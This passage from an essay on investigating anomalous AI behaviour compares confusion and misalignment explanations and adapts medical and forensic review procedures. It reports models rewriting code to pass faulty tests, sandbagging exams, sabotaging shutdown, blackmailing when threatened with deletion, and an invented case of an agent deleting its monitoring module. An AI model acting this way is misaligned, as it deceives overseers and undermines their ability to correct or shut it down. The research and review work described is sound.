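| Laziness | With fewer errors to fix, Kimi should use the workaround less | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| Misunderstanding: Kimi thought it was not supposed to fix the errors | When asked about the task as an outsider, it should sometimes advise against fixing them | It never did |
| Concealment: Kimi knew the developer would disapprove and wanted to hide the workaround | When offered a narrow review that would miss the workaround or a broad one that would catch it, it should choose the narrow one more often after cheating than after honest work | It never showed this pattern |

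The researchers conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment. They add that they "could easily be wrong", because the concealment test found nothing, which could have happened for many reasons. Kimi may have suspected a test, or the choice of reviews may have confused it. It may also have known that the workaround was wrong and been unwilling to cover it up.

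A model that knowingly violates the user's intent is misaligned even if it hides nothing. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the specification. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 runs by rewriting its solution to pass the faulty test. In 70 of those runs, it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs and never mentioned the conflict. A test for concealment would clear Kimi K3 in those 70 runs, although it evidently knew that it was departing from the specification.

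The evidence against misunderstanding is also incomplete, because a model that can recognise cheating as an outsider may not have recognised it while working. In a guessing game where Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by reading the secret number from a file, it called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own run, but never when shown the same kind of run as an outsider. Anthropic found a similar difference when it showed copies of Mythos 5 the evidence that the original had dismissed during its attack.

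The post advises investigators to treat a confirmed prediction as substantial evidence but to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, since the experiment may have been badly built. This is sensible for a single test, but across a whole investigation it could let investigators keep a favourite explanation despite almost any result. The post also mentions the remedy, which is a positive control. For example, before relying on the choice of reviews as a test, investigators could try it on a model they know is hiding something and check whether that model picks the narrow review.

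Researchers can also test the whole method on two models that do the same thing for different reasons. The post describes a rough version in which one model has a secret task of sending money to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's. Another model honestly pays the friend, and the researchers then edit its transcript to put the wrong letter in the address. Both transcripts show the same misdirected payment, but a sound investigation should incriminate only the model with the secret task.

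### Changes that test the wrong thing

A change to the prompt may not have the effect the investigator intended. In another of Aditya and Gerson's tests, R1 took a maths exam and found a document saying that developers would erase its arithmetic knowledge, and not deploy it, if it scored above 50%. R1 sometimes underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The chain of thought suggested it had mistaken the document for an instruction to do badly, so Aditya and Gerson added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability. R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs. It often noticed the sentence but gave the document more weight. More thorough changes reduced the rate to 6.3%. An investigator who had stopped after adding the sentence would probably have rejected confusion as the explanation.

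Changing an experiment's setup can also introduce a new influence on the model's behaviour. When the researchers presented the guessing game as a casual pastime instead of an assessment, Kimi's cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also led Kimi to look for a hidden trick, as in a puzzle, which probably increased cheating. The formal setting may therefore have had a larger effect than the 20-point difference.

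Strong causes can also hide weaker ones, so testing one factor alone can miss its effect. Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar and discovered that the main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. It warned the investors in 65% of runs, and in 59% when the company was in Sweden instead. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, moving the company to Sweden cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

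### The dispute over shutdown

The best-known argument over whether a model was confused or deliberately misbehaving began in 2025, when Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned them that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs. Nobody had asked for sabotage, so the experiment showed that models can interfere with shutdown without being asked, but it did not show why they do.

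Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind then built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, which is stricter than counting only successful sabotage. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when it had no advance warning about shutdown, and in 84% when it was instructed to allow shutdown. In the remaining runs, its reasoning returned to the unfinished maths and often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. When instructed that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs.

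The model also complied in all 1,000 runs when the researchers added that a newer model would replace it. Their wording worked on o3 and o4-mini too, in 500 runs of each version. All three models always complied when the order to shut down came after they had finished the maths. These results rule out a drive to survive strong enough to override a clear instruction in this setting, but the researchers acknowledge that the models may have a weaker preference.

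Palisade tried clearer instructions, which reduced sabotage without always ending it. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Palisade's fuller study in 2026 again found that stating priorities clearly was not always enough. But when the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own test, that wording was less effective than the team's, so part of the disagreement comes from the exact instructions each side used.

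The evidence is mixed on whether models resist shutdown in order to survive. Every model Palisade tested resisted more after a warning that it would "never run again", though Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the story as fictional. When an outside experimenter rewrote the task so that models earned their points by shutting down once notified, the same warning made no appreciable difference to o4-mini and codex-mini. That result is more consistent with a strong habit of completing whatever seems to earn points than with a fear of ending.

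Critics of the Google DeepMind study objected that "ambiguous instructions" mislabelled its finding. A model may reason that staying switched on will help it finish the task, yet still give way when an instruction is explicit enough. In that case the instruction overrides the reasoning, but doesn't show that it never took place. Nanda replied that people can use the prompt to limit a goal that comes from it, and that he would worry far more about lasting goals of the model's own. One critic answered that the danger is much the same if every new copy of a model works out for itself that staying on is useful.

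The experiments don't settle that argument, but it gives reviewers a third explanation to consider, separate from confusion and a wish to survive. The agent may have resisted because resisting helped with its task. A form that offered only the other two explanations would leave this one out.

### Ten alarming cases with benign explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the shutdown experiments among ten worrying behaviours that turned out, on investigation, to have benign explanations.

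| Behaviour | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results | It took the situation for an attempt to plant instructions |
| Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research | They may have suspected a jailbreak |
| Claude Mythos Preview took aggressive steps that users would not endorse | Its drive to complete the task outweighed the risks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people when threatened with deletion | The prompt told it to consider its ability to pursue its goals; without that line, blackmail fell from 86% to 18% |
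| Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions in tests | It saw the tests as puzzles or as simulations without consequences |
| Models disabled a shutdown mechanism | They were unsure whether the maths or the shutdown took priority |
| Gemini models took the very action that a test was looking for | They recognised the test and chose that action on purpose |
| Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool | The tool had failed, and the behaviour ended once the instructions covered that case |
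| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote practice answers into a prompt that was meant to improve general maths ability | Poor judgement; it stopped when it had to record after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this |
| DeepSeek R1 underperformed in a maths exam | It read a document about consequences as an instruction |

Some of these explanations are less benign than the list's title suggests, and in several rows the investigation weakened the most alarming explanation without establishing an innocent one. Without the line in the prompt, Opus 4.1 still blackmailed people in 18% of runs. Mythos Preview's zeal resembles the recklessness that Anthropic classified as misalignment when it reassessed its security incidents. Kimi stopped copying answers when it had to report the risk, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself.

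The post's claim that investigations in the literature have largely found benign explanations is stronger than the list supports. The list gives no base rate, and it reflects which cases researchers chose to study. Two of the cases are the post's own experiments, and two others come from Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who advised Aditya and Gerson's project. Most of the cases come from artificial tests, where odd instructions and missing information give a model more to be confused about than ordinary work usually does.

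The methods also favour benign findings. If confusion is the cause, a clearer prompt can make the behaviour disappear, giving researchers a clean result to publish. There is no similarly easy way to demonstrate deliberate misbehaviour, and the post says true cases are likely to be especially hard to prove. Benign explanations could therefore make up most of the published findings even if they accounted for a much smaller share of actual cases. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers tests of three Claude models, describes such evaluations as still at an early stage.

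The 86% figure comes from one older model under one prompt, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests.

The list helps a reviewer who is about to write "sabotage" without having considered a failed tool or a misread instruction. It does harm if the reviewer remembers only that such cases usually turn out to be confusion. "Probably confusion" would then be another initial frame, and a comfortable one because it lets a developer keep the model running. Anthropic's first account of its own incidents also leaned towards that explanation. A researcher who has spent years on such cases says AI laboratories already tend to assume a misbehaving model was just confused.

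### A conclusion about o3 that went too far

That researcher was responding to Aditya and Gerson, who had gone beyond their evidence in this direction. After finding that confusion explained R1's sandbagging, they tested OpenAI's o3 with the same two changes. One removed a line about deployment and made the document longer and less like an instruction. The other moved the threat into a log of deleted text, with a note that the policy still applied but that models weren't meant to see it. Sandbagging mostly disappeared in o3 too, and they wrote that in both models it was "fully explained by instruction ambiguity".

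The researcher, who had co-authored an earlier study of o3, objected that it had found more than confusion. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score would affect its deployment or erase its abilities, but not when a high score would have other consequences. A co-author of the later work replied that the prompt in those experiments had also mentioned deployment, which could have confused the model in those cases alone. The researcher then produced results from prompts without that line, with 200 runs per condition. With many of these prompts, o3 still sandbagged significantly when its deployment or abilities were at stake, and it did not sandbag when the consequences were unrelated.

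The author accepted that these results answered the objection. The author had already withdrawn the sentence about o3, calling confusion consistent with the evidence but "far from conclusive", and said the post should have either discussed the earlier findings or left o3 out. The authors had seen less of o3's reasoning than of R1's. They said so elsewhere in the post but left that caveat out of the concluding sentence. They remained confident about R1.

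The critic still thinks the changes prove little, because some combination of changes can make almost any misbehaviour disappear. The author answers that they designed the changes on R1 only to remove confusion, then tried them on o3 once, without searching for a version that worked. That is a good defence against the charge of searching. But deleting a line about deployment may also weaken any motive the model has to get deployed, so the first change can't separate confusion from deliberate misbehaviour. The log of deleted text is better evidence because it left the threat in force.

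The exchange shows the risk of explaining one model's anomalous output with a cause established in a different one. That cause is a good hypothesis when the two models behave in the same way, but reviewers still have to test it in the second model. The post had devoted much of its length to careful method, yet it took someone who knew the earlier experiments in detail to notice the problem.

### Detectors that were wrong in both directions

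All of these comparisons depend on counting misbehaviour correctly. In 2026, a team measuring covert scheming learned only by reading transcripts that its automatic detectors had made large errors, overcounting in some cases and undercounting in others.

A faulty detector made OpenAI's o1 appear to misbehave 40 percentage points more often when the model believed nobody was evaluating it. The test began with an empty results file, so the detector recorded a covert violation for missing entries on the model's first turn, when it had only read files. Nothing the model did later could clear the violation. Of the 712 runs affected by this fault, 676 were false positives, and correcting it reduced the gap to zero.

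Another result made Claude Opus 4.6 look indifferent. When the model learned that a harmful AI system was about to be deployed alongside it, the detector recorded a reaction in only 12% of runs. A classifier that read the transcripts found a reaction in all 60. In 88% of them, the model had objected openly and advised against the deployment, which a detector for secret sabotage doesn't count. The 12% was an accurate measure of covert action, but it was mistaken for a measure of whether the model had responded at all. The team nearly dropped another model, Minimax-M3, for the same reason. It had seemed to do almost nothing, but it had reacted in 79% of these runs.

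The team checked the new classifier against 35 transcripts that one person had labelled separately, and it agreed on every one. This shows that the classifier matches that person's reading, but not necessarily anyone else's. The bug in the o1 test doesn't depend on such judgements. The team thinks that reading ten transcripts at the start would have exposed both problems.

Automatic evaluators can also report things that never happened. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, human checkers compare each action the evaluator describes with screenshots of the run. At this stage they are told to ignore words such as "malicious" and "harmful" and establish only whether the action took place. But they still see these words, and the earlier experiments on radiologists and forensic examiners give some reason to doubt that people can ignore them.

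AISI repeatedly adjusted its monitor for cheating in tests to reduce false alarms, then used examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. It therefore reports its counts as lower bounds. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a security test impossible to solve, and the model went as far in trying to cheat as running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The model had no legitimate way to succeed, although it could have given up. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises against impossible tests because misbehaviour in them is hard to interpret.

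### Whether there is a motive to find

Aditya and Gerson's own results support a deeper objection, that a model may have no stable motive for an investigation to uncover. In the guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking's runs fell into two kinds, one that ended in cheating about 80% of the time and one that almost never did. The difference appeared within the first few paragraphs of reasoning, before the model had interacted with the game. Runs that began with thoughts about the rules and the grading were more likely to end in cheating than runs that began with the problem itself. Kimi K2.5 normally cheated in only 6 of 99 runs, but when the researchers had it continue from the opening paragraph of one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29.

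A reader of the post, who credits the core of the argument to a conversation with Claude, concluded that the question "what does the model want?" may have no answer. On this view, the experiments show which pattern of reasoning a setting triggers and how easily a small change replaces it with another.

This is a strong argument against judging a model's character from a single transcript, since a chance opening paragraph may have determined what the model did. It is weaker against explanations that predict behaviour in new conditions. The hypothesis that Kimi was lazy predicted that it would cut corners less as the work shrank, and it did. Investigators should drop that hypothesis if it fails to predict what Kimi does in other tasks. If it succeeds, it is useful whether or not anything inside the model resembles reluctance.

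Gupta and colleagues advise against using the language of intent without evidence about the causal mechanism inside a model, which they distinguish from evidence about behaviour or function. They also want researchers to write down two to five other explanations for the same pattern, such as role-play, confusion or following instructions, and to add a harmless change as a control. By this standard, "Kimi is lazy" becomes "Kimi uses the workaround more often when there is more to fix". A reviewer loses little by writing it that way, and the next reader can see what was observed without first being given an interpretation.

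Asking when a behaviour occurs is more modest than asking why, and often more practical. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that investigators should identify the conditions under which a behaviour occurs, especially the most harmful ones. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated flagrantly at puzzles, and prompts did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. A developer could act on that without determining Gemini's motive, although the motive would still matter when choosing between a simple filter and stronger protection.

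### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, can undermine all of these experiments. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or worse, as the Gemini models did when they deliberately took the action that a test was designed to detect. Kimi's failure to choose the narrow review would mean little if Kimi had guessed why it was offered that choice.

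Aditya and Gerson distinguish between a model noticing what the researchers want to measure and simulation awareness, in which it notices only that its surroundings are artificial. They consider simulation awareness less of a problem, because such a model doesn't know which behaviour would make it look good. In the funding email test, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it warned the investors about as often in those runs as in the others. Aditya and Gerson took this as a sign that the suspicion had not changed its behaviour.

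But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. One reader pointed out that Kimi might have been aware in nearly every run and mentioned it in only a few, so the comparison may have been between two groups of aware runs. How often models mention evaluation also depends heavily on the set-up. In the study with the faulty detectors, they mentioned it 60% to 87% of the time when a memo said their actions were being logged and reviewed. With an everyday memo that didn't mention monitoring, the range was 0% to 40%, though from only ten runs per model. Their actions did not differ between supposed testing and supposed deployment with either memo, which is mildly reassuring about those models in those scenarios.

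Recent models suspect much more often that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

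Aditya and Gerson excluded runs in which the model mentioned a test. Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, so the same exclusion would leave only about four runs in every hundred for the comparison they relied on. Those runs would also be unrepresentative, because something about them kept the model from becoming suspicious or from saying so. Setting the suspicious runs aside therefore no longer lets researchers find out whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour, and the 96% rate doesn't itself show that it did.

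Researchers can instead vary the model's suspicion that a situation isn't real by adding or removing signs that it is, as Anthropic did when it reran its incidents. Starting from the transcript of a real incident also avoids some of the clumsy details that show a model it is in an invented test. The model may still mistake the situation for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did when it was on the actual internet.

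## Review procedures adapted from medicine, and how to test them

A reviewer who can rerun a transcript still has to decide which explanations to test, when to stop, and what colleagues should believe in the meantime. Six procedures might keep a wrong initial frame from determining those decisions. Most adapt medical or research practice, and the fourth also draws on forensic science, where examiners comparing fingerprints or bullets often know things about the suspect that could bias them. Nobody seems to have tried these procedures on reviewers of anomalous AI outputs, so the evidence comes from doctors, forensic examiners and a few AI cases.

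### An intake note without a cause

Whoever receives the alert writes down what changed, when, during which task, and what nobody has checked yet. They don't name a cause or use words that imply one. For example, they write "module missing from the monitoring folder" rather than "agent hid its logs", and they don't write "deleted" until someone has found the command that deleted the module. If the monitor's output includes a suggested cause or a confidence score, they store it separately for the reviewer to open after writing a first assessment.

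The medical evidence that such labels matter is fairly good. Emergency doctors tested less often for a lung clot when the triage note named heart failure, and a randomly assigned wrong diagnosis misled most of the students in Basel. An experiment on face recognition is a reason to hide the monitor's score as well. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator when the software had supposedly given that candidate a higher score, although the scores were assigned at random. None of the candidates was the perpetrator, but 74% of participants identified one as the perpetrator anyway, though some would probably have done so without any scores.

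There is less evidence that removing a label makes people more accurate, because a correct label can help. If a monitor is usually right about causes, hiding its suggestion will lead reviewers to misjudge some cases they would otherwise have gotten right. The note takes a few minutes. People who have to contain a possible attack should see the whole alert immediately, since they can restrict an agent without deciding why it acted.

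AI Investigations, a set of open guides for people who look into AI incidents, starts from a similar principle. Investigators rarely know at first whether an agent acted by itself, was used by someone or was the target of an attack, so the classification should be a result of the investigation. The guide to the first four hours also warns that stopping an agent can destroy evidence. Responders should first revoke its credentials, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and kill the process only if all of that fails. They should also wait before asking the agent why it acted, because its answer would be another early explanation, and a persuasive one.

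### A list of causes for this kind of anomaly

The reviewer then works through a prepared list of causes for the type of event, here "oversight software missing or disabled". The eight explanations from the start of the example would do as a first version. The list gives each cause a finding that would distinguish it from the closest alternative, because students in Berlin and Dublin often wrote down the right diagnosis and then rejected it. The last line is blank, for a cause not on the list.

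This procedure has the best trial result of the six. The students in Berlin were much more accurate when their list contained the answer, although other checklist trials had mixed results. A list without the answer did not help them, so the blank line may do little in the current case. It may be more useful for later cases, because an entry that a reviewer writes there becomes a new item on the list if later tests confirm it.

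Using the list should add a minute or two per case, but someone has to build it from solved cases and keep it current, which is harder when there are few of them. Printing "deliberate subversion" on every form will probably raise the probability reviewers assign to it, as longer lists did for the Stanford doctors. A developer can check for this by comparing verdicts before and after adding an item.

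### Pauses tied to a decision

A diagnostic timeout should be required before a reviewer closes a case, before the developer publishes a cause, and before anyone does something irreversible, such as deleting the files needed for a rerun. Tying timeouts to these steps means nobody has to remember to take one. The reviewer writes down the finding that fits the verdict worst and the unread or untested evidence most likely to overturn it, then checks that evidence. When a case changes hands, the new reviewer also notes what anyone has learned since the label was first applied. If nobody has learned anything new, the label should be treated as no more certain than it was.

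The evidence for pausing is weak. In medical trials, extra time and general reflection mostly failed to improve accuracy, although reasoning tools showed a small gain in pooled results. In *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in the legal system, Dror (2025) argues that awareness does not stop a bias and that trying to resist one can even strengthen it. This is a reason to end the pause with a search or a test rather than a resolution to be careful.

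A timeout might have helped with Anthropic's July report, because the evidence that fit poorly was already in the text. A reviewer asking "what fits worst?" could have pointed out that Mythos 5 kept explaining away signs that the internet was real. We can only guess whether Anthropic would have changed its verdict.

An ordinary timeout might take fifteen minutes, plus whatever it takes to get the missing evidence. Delaying publication can do much more harm if other companies need a warning. In that case, the developer can immediately publish what happened without settling on a cause.

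### A second reader who has not seen the label

The forensic precedent comes partly from the FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Senior examiners declared themselves 100% certain that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing was his. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes how information reached the examiners in a harmful order. A database search had already ranked Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners compared it with the print from the scene without first analysing each separately, and they knew that Mayfield was on a watch list. The colleagues who verified the match knew what the first examiner had concluded.

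Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure for controlling that order. The examiner analyses the evidence from the scene, records the result, and only then sees the suspect's sample. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who examines the disputed document before looking at the suspect's handwriting. An expanded version also covers work without such comparisons, including digital forensics.

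Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the expanded version into a worksheet. Someone scores each piece of information from 1 to 5 on its power to bias, its openness to interpretation and its irrelevance to the task. Examiners see information with low scores first and may never see the rest. The scores below are suggestions from the article, and the last column applies them to the deleted module.

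| Forensic information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Counterpart in the AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | Commands run and files changed |
| Ranking from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 | The monitor's heading and score |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 | The first reader's verdict |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | The agent's own account of its actions |

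The procedure in the last row has to be adapted for AI outputs. A fingerprint examiner learns nothing about the print from a confession, but an agent's reasoning is part of what a reviewer has to explain. The second reader should therefore see the commands and file changes first, then the instructions and the agent's reasoning, and should record a conclusion before seeing the first reader's verdict. If the verdict then changes that conclusion, the second reader should write down why, as worksheet users do with database scores.

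Before reading the transcript from start to finish, the second reader also estimates how probable individual commands and lines of reasoning would be under each explanation. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw one output at a time recognised signs of a real system far more often than the model had during its run, though people may not behave the same way. The selection of items can reflect the first reader's interpretation, so at least half of them should be a random sample from the transcript.

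Breast screening provides the largest test of hiding a first verdict. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used the records of 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms each had two readers. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests, the second agreed in about 75% of cases if they could see that decision and 70% if they could not (modelled figures for women at their first screening). When the first reader had not recalled her, hiding the decision made no difference.

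Hiding the first reader's decision thus made second readers a little more independent, but it isn't clear that it made screening more accurate. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the decision hidden and 0.86% with it visible, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Of the women they recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible. Most screening centres used only one of the two arrangements, so the centres may have differed in other ways. One sign that they did is that first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind.

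A blind second reader will still miss some errors. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates from test results that when one examiner wrongly rules out a matching print, an independent examiner would repeat the error 19% of the time. Reviewers of AI outputs might share a larger proportion of their errors, especially if they have all read the same alarming or reassuring cases. A second copy of the same AI analyst is a poor substitute for an independent reader, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI.

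This procedure requires a second reading and time to settle disagreements. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that 8 of 40 blind checks of firearms evidence led to a consultation between the two examiners. They agreed each time, so no case went to a third examiner. If reviewers disagreed as often, a developer would need to arrange a discussion in about a fifth of cases. Reviewers cannot read a transcript of millions of tokens in full even once, so this procedure makes sense only for serious cases and for the most important parts of the record.

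### Predictions on paper before a rerun

Before rerunning the agent, the reviewer writes down what each remaining explanation predicts, how many runs to do, and which result would count against the favoured explanation. If two explanations predict the same result, the reviewer needs another test to distinguish them. Where possible, the plan should include a positive control, such as running the same test on a model the developer built to hide something.

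Model forensics already involves deriving predictions from rival explanations. Writing the predictions down before testing creates a dated record that others can check. This should make it harder for reviewers to decide afterwards that a failed prediction was never important. That is a real danger, since physicians readily interpret new information in favour of their first diagnosis. But no trial has shown that reviewers who write down predictions reach better verdicts, so the case for this step rests mostly on logic. Written predictions also can't fix a bad test. When a single clarifying sentence failed to stop R1 from underperforming, the result was misleading, and it would have been just as misleading with a prediction written down beforehand.

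Writing takes a few minutes, but the reruns need computing time, a copy of the files as they were, and continued access to the model. METR's investigators did not have that access for the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

### A verdict with a reopening date

When closing a case, the reviewer records a probability for each remaining explanation, a list of what is still unexplained, and a date on which a named person will look again. New evidence reopens the case sooner. On that date, the named person confirms the verdict, changes it, or extends it once. After that, only new evidence can reopen the case.

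Calling an explanation "provisional" is not enough, since the word disappeared from the notes of the patient with the brain tumour. Anthropic did better in July when it promised to update its account, and it withdrew its main conclusion about six weeks later. One company's correction can't show how often a fixed review date would lead to corrections.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, fingerprint examiners who had wrongly ruled out a match did not repeat about 70% of those errors when they saw the prints again months later. But a second look can also undo a correct decision. Quigley-McBride and colleagues, citing the same research, report that examiners changed their conclusions about 10% of the time when they saw the same prints twice. A reviewer who changes a decision on a second look should therefore have to give a reason.

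Reopening a case is useful only if its records still exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a policy violation, and that some business customers had agreements that developers would store nothing. A reviewer who plans to reopen a case in six weeks has to extend the storage period on the first day. Longer storage takes up disk space and somewhat reduces privacy, because agents' logs contain users' prompts and files.

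### The deleted module on one form

The completed form below is for the coding agent that deleted its monitoring module. All entries are invented. The first reader received the intake note but not the alert's heading, "possible sabotage".

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intake, day 1 | Logging module missing from the monitoring folder after an agent run. Task: make a slow service respond faster. The agent's closing summary does not mention the module. Not checked: whether the module moved, and which command affected it. Agent suspended, transcript and files saved, storage extended to day 90. Monitor's heading and score sealed. |
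| Causes, day 1 | Eight listed. Faulty detector crossed out: the module is nowhere on the disk. Planted instruction crossed out: none in the files the agent read. Blank line: "another program deleted it", crossed out after the log showed the agent's own command. |
| First reader, day 2 | Misread instruction 50%, wrong path setting 25%, subversion 15%, other 10% |
| Second reader, day 2 | Misread instruction 35%, wrong path setting 25%, subversion 30%, other 10%. The readers disagree about the line "the user won't need this". |
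| Predictions, day 3 | Twenty reruns of each version. If the path setting was the cause, correcting it stops the deletions. If the agent wanted to cut delays, a note that logging takes almost no time stops them. If it wanted to hide its actions, neither change makes much difference. |
| Results, day 4 | The agent deleted the module in 14 runs with nothing changed, 13 with the path corrected and 2 with the note. |
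| Timeout, day 4 | Fits worst: the omission from the summary. Unread: the agent's other work that week. A search of it found no other change to monitoring. |
| Provisional verdict, day 5 | Misread instruction 60%, exploited scoring rule 20%, subversion 12%, other 8%. Unsettled: whether the agent knew the engineer would object. Module restored; agent stays restricted. |
| Reopening | Day 40, or at once if an agent changes monitoring again. Responsible: the head of another team. |

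The reruns nearly rule out the path setting. They don't distinguish a misread instruction from a scoring rule that rewarded speed, because under either explanation the agent would have less reason to delete a module that adds almost no time. The next test should change the scoring rule and keep the instruction the same.

The developer also keeps the agent restricted, even though the most likely explanation is innocent, because subversion, at 12%, is still above the 10% threshold for escalation used earlier. A form with room for only one cause would have omitted subversion, and a manager who read only "misread instruction" would probably have put the agent back to work.

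### Too much caution

Procedures that make reviewers doubt the first explanation can also make them doubt a correct one. In a Dutch screening study that Cooper and colleagues cite, blind double reading detected 83% of cancers, compared with 76% when the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. One type of biopsy rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screenings and another from 4.7 to 5.9. That programme had no third reader to settle disagreements.

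The rule for disagreements can matter more than the blinding. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 alerts involve real subversion, and that each reader recognises 70% of the real cases and wrongly accuses the agent in 5% of the others. If the readers make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows:

| Who must suspect subversion | Real cases found, of 20 | False accusations, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
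| A single reader | 14 | 49 |
| Either of two readers | 18 | 96 |
| Both readers | 10 | 2 |
| Two readers, with a third if they disagree | 16 | 7 |

Only adding a third reader improves on a single reader in both columns. Real readers find the same cases hard, so the true gain would be smaller. If the second reader copies the first, the third never sees the case, which is why Cooper and colleagues worry about the second reader seeing the first reader's decision.

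Blinding can also remove information the reader needs. Suppose the engineer's team had said in a message that it planned to replace the monitoring software that week. If the person at intake removes the message along with the rest of the background, the second reader may mistake an authorised change for sabotage. Quigley-McBride and colleagues point out that the same fact can be irrelevant in one discipline and essential in another. The type of crime, for example, matters to a bloodstain analyst but not to a fingerprint examiner. No one has worked out such distinctions for AI transcripts. Delaying information is therefore safer than deleting it, and the second reader should be able to ask for a missing fact.

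Repeatedly reopening old cases takes time away from new ones, so it helps to allow only one extension without new evidence. Reviewers might also protect themselves by writing "cause undetermined" whenever a case is difficult. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* reports that almost half of the answers in one proficiency test for firearms examiners were "inconclusive", and the field still disputes when such an answer counts as an error. A reviewer who leaves a case undetermined should have to name the evidence that would decide it, and the case should stay open if that evidence exists and is easy to get.

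### How existing guidance compares

Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed framework for agents. They divide causes into system factors, such as training data and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a broken tool; and cognitive errors. A cognitive error can occur when an agent observes its surroundings, interprets them, decides what to do or acts. They use "cognitive error" for visible faults in behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as people do.

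Their scheme would improve the list of causes for the deleted module. The agent may have overlooked a comment explaining what the module was for, or read it without understanding that the module served human overseers. It may have understood and put speed first, or it may have meant to switch the module off for a test and deleted it by accident. The single entry "lack of skill" would cover several of these causes, although putting speed first could be misalignment and the others are mistakes.

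Ezell and colleagues also identify which records could reveal each cause, and recommend that developers keep complete logs, version histories and details of the tools. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let a hidden instruction in an email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Public information does not show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instruction as malicious or recognised it and complied anyway. They leave both possibilities open and list the logs that might show which happened.

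AI Investigations criticises the framework for not covering goal-directed behaviour or the comparison of competing hypotheses. The criticism is a little harsh, since the framework is meant to generate hypotheses and identify evidence for testing them. But it has no step for comparing them, hiding an early label, or deciding when to stop. The procedures proposed here would supplement it.

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate AI propensities after "misalignment incidents". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises two groups of questions. The first is about what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further. The second is about what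 caused the behaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

These questions suit an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where nobody doubted that agents had broken in. They start too late for an unexplained alert, because calling it a "misalignment incident" already frames it. A reviewer should first ask whether the event happened as reported and whether an innocent cause would explain it. The part most worth copying is METR's demand that investigators be able to run the models, reconstruct the situation, interview staff and search training data. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts.

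METR's inquiry at OpenAI shows how much investigators' access determines which questions they can answer. METR's text, as reposted by beSpacific (2026), lists earlier incidents during training as outside the inquiry's scope, although they are an obvious place to look for the origin of the behaviour.

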